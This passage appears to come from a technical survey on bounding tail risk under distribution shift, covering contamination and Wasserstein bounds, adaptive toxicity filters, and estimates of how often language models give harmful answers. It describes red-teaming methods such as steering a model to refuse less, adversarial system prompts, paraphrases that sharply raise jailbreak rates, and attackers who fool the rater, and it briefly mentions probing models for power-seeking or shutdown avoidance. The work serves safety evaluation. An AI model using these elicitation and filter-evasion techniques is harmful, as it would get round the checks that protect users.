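A classifier that withstands any change up to a fixed size on every input can still fail when only the average change is limited. Suppose every input has a margin of 0.3 in one classifier and 1 in another. Neither classifier fails when each input can change by at most 0.25. If the limit is instead an average change of 0.01 across all inputs, an attacker can make 3.3% of inputs fail in the first classifier but only 1% in the second.

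For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn the problem into minimising a ramp-shaped loss. This problem isn't convex, but ordinary descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments. The resulting classifiers were also more robust to mislabelled points than those trained on the hinge loss, which grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

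### A few users who send anything

Suppose a share η of the traffic comes from people who send whatever they like, while the rest stays as it was. This is contamination, which Peter Huber introduced to statistics in 1964. If scores can't exceed 1, we can bound its effect on AVaR without any measure of distance.

The most harmful thing these users can do is to make the model score 1 every time. If η is below β, their queries fill a share η/β of the tail, and the worst ordinary queries fill the rest:

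worst-case AVaR = η/β + (1 − η/β) × (mean score of the ordinary queries still in the tail)

Take η = 0.001, β = 0.01 and a nominal AVaR of 0.20. A tenth of the tail now scores 1. If all the ordinary tail scores were 0.20, the AVaR becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. If they were unequal, the mildest ones drop out of the tail and those that remain average more than 0.20. At the extreme, the queries that drop out had a score of zero, and the AVaR is just under 0.30. For any scores between 0 and 1, then:

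worst-case AVaR ≤ nominal AVaR + η/β

Once η reaches β, the attackers can fill the whole tail with scores of 1, and the bound is vacuous. More testing on ordinary traffic doesn't change this. For a service that receives a million queries a day, 10,000 malicious queries are enough at β = 0.01, and 100 are enough at β = 0.0001. Because η measures the share of queries, not users, a single account with a script could be enough. A developer who relies on this bound needs some control over η, for example by limiting how many queries each account can send.

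A Wasserstein ball can cover the same users if we know how far their inputs lie from ordinary ones. If a share η of inputs moves a distance D, the ball needs a radius of η^(1/p) × D. With L = 1, the closed form then adds D × (η/β)^(1/p) to the nominal AVaR. For η = 0.001 and β = 0.01:

| Distance D | Added term, p = 1 | Added term, p = 2 | Added term, direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
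| 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.1 |

The ball gives the better bound at short distances, because a score with slope 1 can't rise by more than 0.3 over a distance of 0.3. At long distances it gives a worse bound, because the closed form doesn't use the fact that scores can't exceed 1. The order-2 figures are higher because a ball large enough to include the few distant inputs also allows other attacks. At D = 1 the order-2 ball has a radius of about 0.032, which is enough to move the worst 1% by 0.32.

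For a chatbot, the direct bound is easier to defend. It requires an estimate of how much traffic is hostile, whereas the Wasserstein bound requires a metric on prompts, a Lipschitz constant and a limit on how unusual a hostile prompt can be.

### Contamination without a maximum score

If harm has no upper limit, even a tiny share of arbitrary inputs makes the worst case infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, start from the formula for the mean, in which the worst case is

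(1 − η) × nominal mean + η × highest possible score

They also consider an attacker who removes ordinary inputs as well as adding bad ones, which a total-variation ball allows. The worst-case mean is then (1 − η) times the mean of the worst 1 − η share of cases, plus η times the highest score. Model B from the beginning had ten scores from 0 to 10, with a mean of 2. If added inputs with the top score make up 10% of the new mix, the mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If one of the harmless inputs is instead replaced with one that scores 10, the mean is 3. For a rare tail the difference hardly matters, since the removed inputs are mild ones that were never in the tail.

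Both formulas contain the highest possible score, so neither is useful for insurance losses. Chen, Berrett and colleagues therefore learn a region that contains nearly all of the ordinary data, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and assume that the contamination falls inside it. They separately bound the contribution of ordinary data outside the region, using an assumption about how heavy its tail is. In their experiments on ordering stock, house prices and classifying online comments, decisions made with this method did better on new data than those from standard robust methods and took less time to compute.

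The approach suits faulty sensors better than attackers, who have no reason to stay within the usual region. It is also hard to use for rare tail risks. With 10,000 points to set the region's size, the method can at best certify with 95% confidence that the region contains all but about 1.4% of ordinary inputs, so the worst 1% could all lie outside it. Reducing the uncovered share to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million points.

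### Small changes everywhere and large changes to a few

A deployed model may face both kinds of change at once, as when every camera image gets slightly noisier and a few people deliberately hold up misleading signs. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies a ball for this case. The ball has two parameters, a distance ε and a share η. It contains every distribution that can be reached from the original by moving probability so that at most a share η of it moves further than ε.

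The Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains the attackers already described as special cases. With η = 0 it is the order-infinity ball, and with ε = 0 it is the total-variation ball. In general, Aolaritei and colleagues prove that it consists of the distributions one can produce in two steps:

1. Move every input by at most ε.
2. Replace a share η of the result with anything.

Any plan the ball allows can be carried out in two steps. The first makes the short moves, of at most ε, and leaves the other inputs where they are. The second makes the long moves, which involve at most a share η of the inputs. Conversely, if someone first moves every input by at most ε and then replaces a share η, only the replaced inputs can end up further than ε from where they started.

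The two steps give a bound on AVaR for scores between 0 and 1. Small moves raise AVaR by at most Lε, and the replacements by at most η/β:

worst-case AVaR ≤ nominal AVaR + L × ε + η/β

In the running example, with ε = 0.002 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.20 + 0.002 + 0.1 = 0.302. Covering both changes with a single Wasserstein ball gives a much looser bound. If the replaced inputs lie at distance 1, an order-1 ball needs a radius of about 0.003, which gives a bound of 0.50, and an order-2 ball gives about 0.52. The order-1 bound is much larger than 0.302 because the ball lets the attacker add up the small moves allowed across all inputs and apply the total distance to inputs in the tail.

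Aolaritei and colleagues bound quantiles by showing that a Lévy–Prokhorov ball around the inputs leads to another around the scores, which reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to one dimension. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses the result for safe planning, describes the effect on the quantile as two corrections. In terms of the tail fraction β, the tester looks up the value-at-risk at β − η instead of β, then adds the largest change in score that a small move can cause. At β = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the first correction uses the score that 0.9% of test inputs exceed.

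However, the ball has a sharp cutoff. With ε = 0.002 and η = 0.001, it excludes a shift that moves 5% of inputs by 0.004, although an order-1 ball of radius 0.0002 would contain it. The parameters are also no easier to choose than a radius, as Long and colleagues found with their damaged photographs.

### An attacker who adapts

Some attackers choose each input based on the model's earlier answers, so their inputs have no fixed distribution.

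A Wasserstein bound can still hold when an attacker adapts over time. If the input distribution at every step stays inside the ball, so does the average over all steps, because we can average the transport plans. But it is hard to know that every step stays inside. An attacker who learns which inputs work can move on to inputs unlike any the tester measured, and the radius then no longer describes the deployment.

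An alternative is to adjust the system while it runs. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single setting θ. In its main example, θ is the cut-off of a toxicity filter, between 0 and 1, and the system withholds any answer that an automatic rater scores above θ. At each step the system fixes θ, receives the inputs, and then learns the true harm score of what it released. The inputs may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the current θ.

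The method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a running guess u at where the tail begins. After each step it computes

surrogate = u + (score − u)₊/β

and then updates the filter:

new θ = θ − step size × (surrogate − target)

A harmful answer makes the surrogate large and the filter stricter. Suppose β = 0.15, the target AVaR is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and u = 0.05. An answer with score 0 gives a surrogate of 0.05 and raises θ by 0.0025. An answer with score 0.8 gives a surrogate of 0.05 + 0.75/0.15 = 5.05 and lowers θ by about 0.25. If u stayed the same, it would take 99 harmless answers to offset one toxic answer.

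The method also updates the guess u at each step. It chooses the u that would have given the lowest total surrogate so far, with a pull towards the middle of the scale to keep u from jumping around. The pull grows more slowly than the total, so it matters less over time.

### Why the method works, and how fast

The proof has three parts:

- Adding up the filter updates shows that the total excess of the surrogates over the target equals the total fall in θ divided by the step size. If θ can't fall without limit, the average excess shrinks to zero.
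- When θ drops below 0, the system withholds every answer and the score is 0. The surrogate can still exceed the target if u is too high, but u then comes down, so θ can't keep falling quickly.
- AVaR is the lowest average surrogate that any single u could have achieved. A result from online learning shows that the changing values of u do almost as well as the best fixed one and can't do much better, so the average surrogate stays close to the true AVaR of the scores.

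After T steps, the AVaR of all scores so far is at most the target plus a constant divided by √T. This holds for every sequence of inputs if scores are bounded and withholding an answer does no harm. Comparable methods that control the mean harm approach their target faster, at a rate of 1/T.

The constant makes the guarantee slow to take effect for rare tails. With a filter that starts fully open and the step size and target above, the proof guarantees an AVaR within 0.1 of the target after about 26,000 steps when β = 0.15, but only after about 660 million steps when β = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and the method may do far better in practice, but for most systems the theorem gives little assurance about the worst 1%.

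### Toxic answers and stock-market crashes

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, to prompts from a public collection designed to draw out toxic text. A toxicity classifier replaced human raters, and the filter was a copy of that classifier retrained on biased data. The target AVaR was 0.1 over the worst 15% of steps. In one run the mix of answers stayed the same, in another it grew steadily more toxic, and in a third it also jumped suddenly.

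In all three runs, the AVaR settled near the target, though more slowly and with larger swings when the mix changed. A fixed filter, set using the first 1,000 samples for comparison, kept the AVaR well below the target because it was very strict. The fixed filter was therefore safer, but the adaptive method let more answers through.

The experiment is a weaker test than the theorem might suggest. The changes in toxicity followed a schedule that didn't respond to the filter, so they simulated drift rather than an adaptive attacker. The reported results also leave out the first 100 steps, when the method is still learning, and a 15% tail is far from rare.

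A second experiment divided money between US stocks and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025, with θ as the fraction in stocks. The target AVaR, the average loss over the worst 15% of days, was about 1%. Over rolling 180-day periods, the AVaR stayed close to this target and rose modestly after the dot-com bubble, in 2008 and after the pandemic. It varied much more when the fraction in stocks was fixed. The assumption of a harmless fallback doesn't quite hold here, because bonds can lose money too.

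### What online control gives up

A Wasserstein bound applies before release. Online control, like the self-adjusting radius described earlier, responds only to harm that has already happened, so it can't prevent the first disastrous answer.

The guarantee also applies to the whole run rather than to each day or week. An AVaR of 0.1 at β = 0.15 permits 1.5% of answers, or 15,000 in a million, to have the highest possible harm score, and they could all come on the same day.

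The method also needs an accurate score soon after every answer. In the experiment, a classifier scored each answer immediately, but in real use, harm may be discovered months later or never. If an attacker fools the rater as well as the model, the filter has no signal to learn from. Even an attacker who gets caught affects other users, because each toxic answer the attacker obtains tightens the filter for everyone else.

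## Language models: rare harmful outputs and changing prompts

An online filter reacts to harmful answers that have already reached users, so a developer also needs to estimate a language model's tail risk before release. The first step is to give each prompt a harm score. Because a language model samples its answers randomly, a prompt it refuses a thousand times can still produce a harmful answer on the next attempt. A natural harm score is therefore the probability that an answer to the prompt is harmful, as judged by a person or an automatic grader.

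Scoring single answers instead of prompts gives a different AVaR. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. The worst 1% of prompts then have an average score of 0.01. But if each answer scores 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the harmful answers fill the worst 1% of cases and AVaR is 1. AVaR over answers is never below AVaR over prompts, because its tail can include only the harmful answers to a prompt. AVaR over prompts shows how dangerous the worst prompts are, which AVaR over answers cannot show because it depends only on the overall rate of harm. Any report of a language model's AVaR has to state which of the two it is.

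### How often one prompt leads to harm

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer. A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

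| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it refuse less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

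estimated harm probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × P(answer under the original model)/P(answer under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001. A hundred samples from the unsafe version contain about ten occurrences, so the estimate is about 10 × 0.001/100 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. A hundred samples from the original would almost certainly contain none.

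In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates are right on average but are not upper bounds. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, most runs will miss that answer and give estimates that are too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the grader's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

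*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on the probability of a harmful answer that hold with certainty. It searches the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Each extension takes one pass through the model, which gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A fixed automatic check then labels each finished answer as acceptable or harmful. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the harmful ones 0.05, the remaining 0.25 is unresolved, so the probability of harm is between 0.05 and 0.30. These limits hold whenever the search stops, and they narrow as it continues.

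To get a sound nominal AVaR on a given set of test prompts, a tester can use the upper limit on each prompt's harm probability as its harm score. But the lower and upper limits can be far apart. On 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the average harm probability of Qwen3-4B was between 9.2% and 31.6%. Even at 9.2%, AVaR over answers is 1 for β = 0.01. The search covered answers of at most 32 tokens and took about two minutes per prompt.

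Wadhwa and colleagues also ran the verifier on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to a final answer whose certified chance of being insecure was above 10%. A tester who scored the reasoning instead of the answer would have missed these cases.

To extend the limits to a distribution of prompts, the researchers paired ordinary test requests with adversarial system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the user's message. They drew 300 pairs at random for each task and counted those with a certified harm probability above 10%. At 95% confidence, the share of such prompts in the whole distribution is:

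| Task | Certified share of risky prompts |
|---|---|
| Leaking private email addresses | At least 42% for all five models |
| Writing insecure code | At least 27% for all five, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Producing toxic text | At least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 83% to 90% for the other three |

These figures can prove that a model is unsafe on a distribution but not that it is safe, because undecided prompts are counted as not risky. To claim safety, the tester has to count them as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 54 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were undecided, so the risky share of the sample is between 18% and 53%. The certificate assumes that future prompts come from the same bank of requests and adversarial instructions, so it does not cover newly invented jailbreaks.

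### Forecasting prompts too rare to test

A tester with a thousand harm probabilities can try to extrapolate to the worst prompt among a million. Jones and colleagues do this using extreme value theory. They find that if pₙ is the harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln(−ln pₙ) often rises almost linearly with ln n once n is large, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln pₙ by roughly the same factor. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

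Here is an invented example in which that factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts n | Harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | Test set |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Test set |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | Forecast |

The same curve gives the AVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction β of prompts. At β = 0.0001 it is about 0.08, although a test set of 1,000 prompts probably contains none from that tail.

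Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers computed the probability that each of several Claude models would give one specific dangerous answer, which takes far less computation than sampling many answers. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

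A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku involved sampling answers and checking whether a telltale keyword appeared. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 0.5. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

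The experiments also show that a deployment can be dangerous even if no single prompt is. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same generator, so the tests satisfied the method's assumption that the two distributions match. The researchers say they did not study adaptive attackers or new uses of a model.

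Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future prompts has a harm probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They took 309 of the StrongREJECT requests, had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to evaluation and 70% to deployment. The forecasts matched the deployment prompts well. But a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets, so the experiment tested the forecasts on new wordings of familiar requests, not on new kinds of request.

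Forecasts did worse on real prompts in Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their analysis divides the error into three parts:

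- The ten highest test scores are noisy, and the usual way of fitting the line pushes the forecast upwards. If the tail is exactly straight and deployment is 100 times larger than the test set, the average forecast fits a deployment 4.6 times larger still. This agrees with the earlier finding that forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- The true tail may curve away from the line, which can push the forecast in either direction.
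- Deployment may contain a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

If the dangerous kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that m test prompts contain none of it while N deployed prompts contain at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

In the opening example, the test has 1,000 prompts and one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous. If the deployed model then receives a million prompts, there is a 99% chance that the test contains no dangerous prompts but the deployment contains at least one. A better forecasting method can't fix the problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

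Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test part and a large deployment part, and use results on the test part to forecast results on the deployment part. They tried this in a game where the model must never reveal a password and about 0.3% of the prompts are optimised attacks. On new passwords, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk.

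A model can also become more predictable by becoming more harmful. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a training signal only if it would lower the risk of the prompt it came from. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

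The experiment also tested a deliberate shift, with the mildest family of attacks in the test data and the other families in deployment. This shift raised the original model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training under the same shift reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but it required samples of the deployment prompts. The experiment did not cover a shift that the developer had not anticipated.

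### A tiny shift with a large effect

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that the score that one prompt in N exceeds can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between the test and deployment distributions if N is large enough, however small the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them.

In a numerical example of their construction, scores have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so one prompt in a million scores above 13.8. Raising the scores of two prompts in a million by 23.8 each shifts the distribution by an order-1 Wasserstein distance of at most 2 × 23.8/1,000,000, or about 0.00005. Yet the score that one prompt in a million exceeds rises by at least 10.

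The order-1 AVaR bound holds for this shift. At β = 0.000001, its added term is about 0.000048/0.000001 = 48, while the actual AVaR rises by about 10.7, so the proof and the closed form are consistent. Both show that a small order-1 distance does little to limit risk far out in the tail.

### Setting a filter before release

A developer can also hold AVaR below a target by filtering answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose the filter's cut-off once, before release. Their method belongs to conformal control, a family of techniques that use rated examples to choose a setting so that harm stays below a target on new examples from the same source. It needs no assumptions about how the language model works. An automatic rater scores each answer for toxicity, and human ratings determine how strict the cut-off must be:

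1. For each calibration prompt, generate several answers and collect human ratings of them.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the answers that the automatic rater scores below it. Record the worst human rating among them, or zero if none remain.
3. Estimate the AVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which this total is at or below the target, both there and at every stricter cut-off.

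Once deployed, the model generates answers until one passes. The guarantee holds even if the automatic rater disagrees badly with people, because human ratings set the cut-off. But a worse rater leads to a stricter cut-off, so the model needs more attempts per answer.

Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from a public collection. They used a toxicity classifier in place of the human raters and biased copies of it as the automatic rater. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The measured AVaR did not exceed the target in any setting.

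The theorem for the paper's main method holds only in the limit, as the number of calibration prompts grows, although the paper claims guarantees for finite samples. Two stricter versions hold for finite samples. The simpler one allows for an error in the measured share of answers below any given rating. With 6,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, that error can be 1.75 percentage points, so the method has to treat the worst 1.75% of cases as maximally toxic. These cases make up 17.5% of the tail at β = 0.1 and all of it at β = 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous at β = 0.01.

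The guarantee also requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can allow for some change by calibrating the filter to a lower limit. If a share η of future prompts may be arbitrary and ratings run from 0 to 1, those prompts add at most η/β to AVaR, by the earlier contamination bound. To keep AVaR within 0.25 when β = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the developer would calibrate the filter to 0.20. At β = 0.01, the same share could add 0.5, twice the limit, so no cut-off would be strict enough.

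### How far apart are two prompts?

The contamination bound doesn't help when most prompts change a little, as they do when a model gains new users or people learn to phrase their requests differently. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) is about measuring such drift and its effect on performance. A measured drift could serve as the radius of a Wasserstein ball, but only if the ball is defined with the same metric. A fall in average performance also may not show how much harm increases among the worst 1% of answers.

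The simplest metric on prompts is the edit distance, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into the other. For example, "How do I unlock my phone?" and "How do I unlock her phone?" are one word apart. Suppose a model answers both helpfully, and the grader rates the first answer harmless and the second harmful. The harm score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of one word, so L = 1. L can't be higher under this metric, because scores range from 0 to 1 and different prompts are at least one word apart.

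Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is useful only for very small shifts, because a word is a large unit of distance. In the running example, the order-1 bound becomes vacuous at a radius of 0.008, or an average of 0.008 changed words per prompt. Changing one word in one prompt out of a hundred exceeds that radius. If people reword their requests and change four words in each, the shift is 500 times the radius.

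The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues collected suggest that real models are not much less sensitive. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. A paraphrase replaced four words: "best way" became "leading method", "spread" became "encourage" and "attitudes" became "stances". For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 0.28, so L is at least 0.28/4 = 0.07 per word. Even if L were exactly 0.07, the bound would be vacuous once people changed one word in every nine prompts.

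This paraphrase was the most harmful of 25, so most rewordings have a smaller effect. But the researchers found shifts of several orders of magnitude across many requests, and the paraphrases were not designed as attacks. Rewording the xenophobic request changes the model's behavior but not the request's meaning, whereas changing "my" to "her" in the phone case alters what the user wants.

An embedding distance tries to ignore wording and compare meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together, and the distance between two prompts is the distance between their lists. The two metrics judge the same changes very differently:

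| Change to the prompt | Edit distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same request in different words | Large | Small |
| One word changes whom the answer could hurt | 1 | Often small |
| Same request in another language | Large | Small, if the embedding covers both languages |
| New instruction beyond the length the embedding reads | Length of the instruction | 0 |

Ordinary rewording moves a prompt only a short distance in an embedding, as a tester would want, but the language model's input is the words, not the embedding. An embedding that recorded only meaning would place the two xenophobic requests at distance zero. Their harm scores differ by 0.28, so no finite L would exist. A real embedding would probably place them slightly apart, and if that distance were 0.05, L would be at least 5.6.

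Adding c to the embedding distance for each changed word makes L finite again, at most 1/c. If people change an average of w words per prompt, the radius must be at least c × w. With L = 1/c, the added term is then at least w/β for any c, which is no better than with edit distance alone. The combined metric helps only if the tester can prove that L is smaller than 1/c.

### What an embedding leaves out

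Suppose a tester fits a smooth function g that predicts the harm score from the embedding, and finds its Lipschitz constant. The closed form then gives a sound bound on the worst-case AVaR of g. The real harm score is g plus a remainder, and the AVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the AVaRs, so

worst-case AVaR of the harm score ≤ nominal AVaR of g + L × δ/β^(1/p) + worst-case AVaR of the remainder

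The tester can measure the remainder on the test prompts. In deployment, the remainder depends on whatever the embedding fails to record, which may include the exact wording that gets past the model's safety training. The distance δ does not bound the remainder, so a certificate that omits it covers the predictor g but not the language model.

The same gap appears if the embedding is computed from only the user's latest message. A new system prompt, a retrieved document or an earlier turn in the conversation can change the answer while the measured distance stays at zero. To cover such changes, the tester has to treat the model's full context as the input, which makes inputs much longer and harder to search.

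### A worst case over listed rewrites

If the tester restricts the ball to a finite list of prompts, the dual formula no longer needs an open-ended search. The following test set is invented to show the calculation. It has 1,000 prompts with 25 rewrites each. Every rewrite differs from its original by four words, and prompts for different requests are at least 12 words apart. The harm scores are:

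| Number of prompts | Score of the original | Scores of the 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | All 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.02 | One 0.42, the others 0.02 |
| 950 | 0 | All 0 |

At β = 0.01 the tail holds ten prompts, and the nominal AVaR is 0.20. Take the order-1 distance, measured in changed words per prompt, and set the price to λ = 0.055 per word. A dangerous rewrite then has a priced score of 0.42 − 4 × 0.055 = 0.20, the same as the prompts already in the tail. The bound is therefore

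0.20 + 0.055 × δ/0.01 = 0.20 + 5.5δ

It is exact until dangerous rewrites fill the whole tail:

| Radius δ, in words per prompt | Dangerous rewrites per 1,000 prompts | Worst-case AVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.255 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.42 |

Beyond a radius of 0.04 the worst case stays at 0.42, because nothing on the list scores higher. The closed form must use the steepest slope on the list, 0.1 per word, so at a radius of 0.02 it gives 0.40, while the worst case is 0.31. If the developer accepts an AVaR of up to 0.40, the critical radius is about 0.036 words per prompt.

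If users reword every request and each picks one of the 25 versions at random, the shift has a distance of four words per prompt, a hundred times the radius at which the worst case levels off. Yet only 1.6 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous rewrites, so they fill 16% of the tail, and AVaR rises to 0.16 × 0.42 + 0.84 × 0.20 ≈ 0.235. The Wasserstein ball gives 0.42 because it includes shifts in which enough users find the dangerous version to fill the tail. This is a sensible assumption if users share jailbreaks, but it is too pessimistic if they choose their words independently, in which case averaging over the rewrites gives a more realistic figure.

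With a real model, the harm scores would be estimates. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the danger, so the tester should check the worst rewrites with fresh samples. Angell and colleagues did this for their most harmful paraphrases, and the new samples agreed with the estimates. They used 1,000 answers per prompt for their main estimates. At that rate, the invented test set would require 26 million answers.

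A larger error comes from rewrites missing from the list. If one of them scored 0.9, the true worst case could be far above 0.42. The calculation is therefore exact for the list but, like an attack, gives only a lower bound for all prompts. The verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues can give an upper bound on the harm score, but each run covers only one prompt. With many runs in parallel, it averages about one prompt every five seconds, so checking the roughly one million prompts that differ from a 20-word prompt by one word would take nearly two months.
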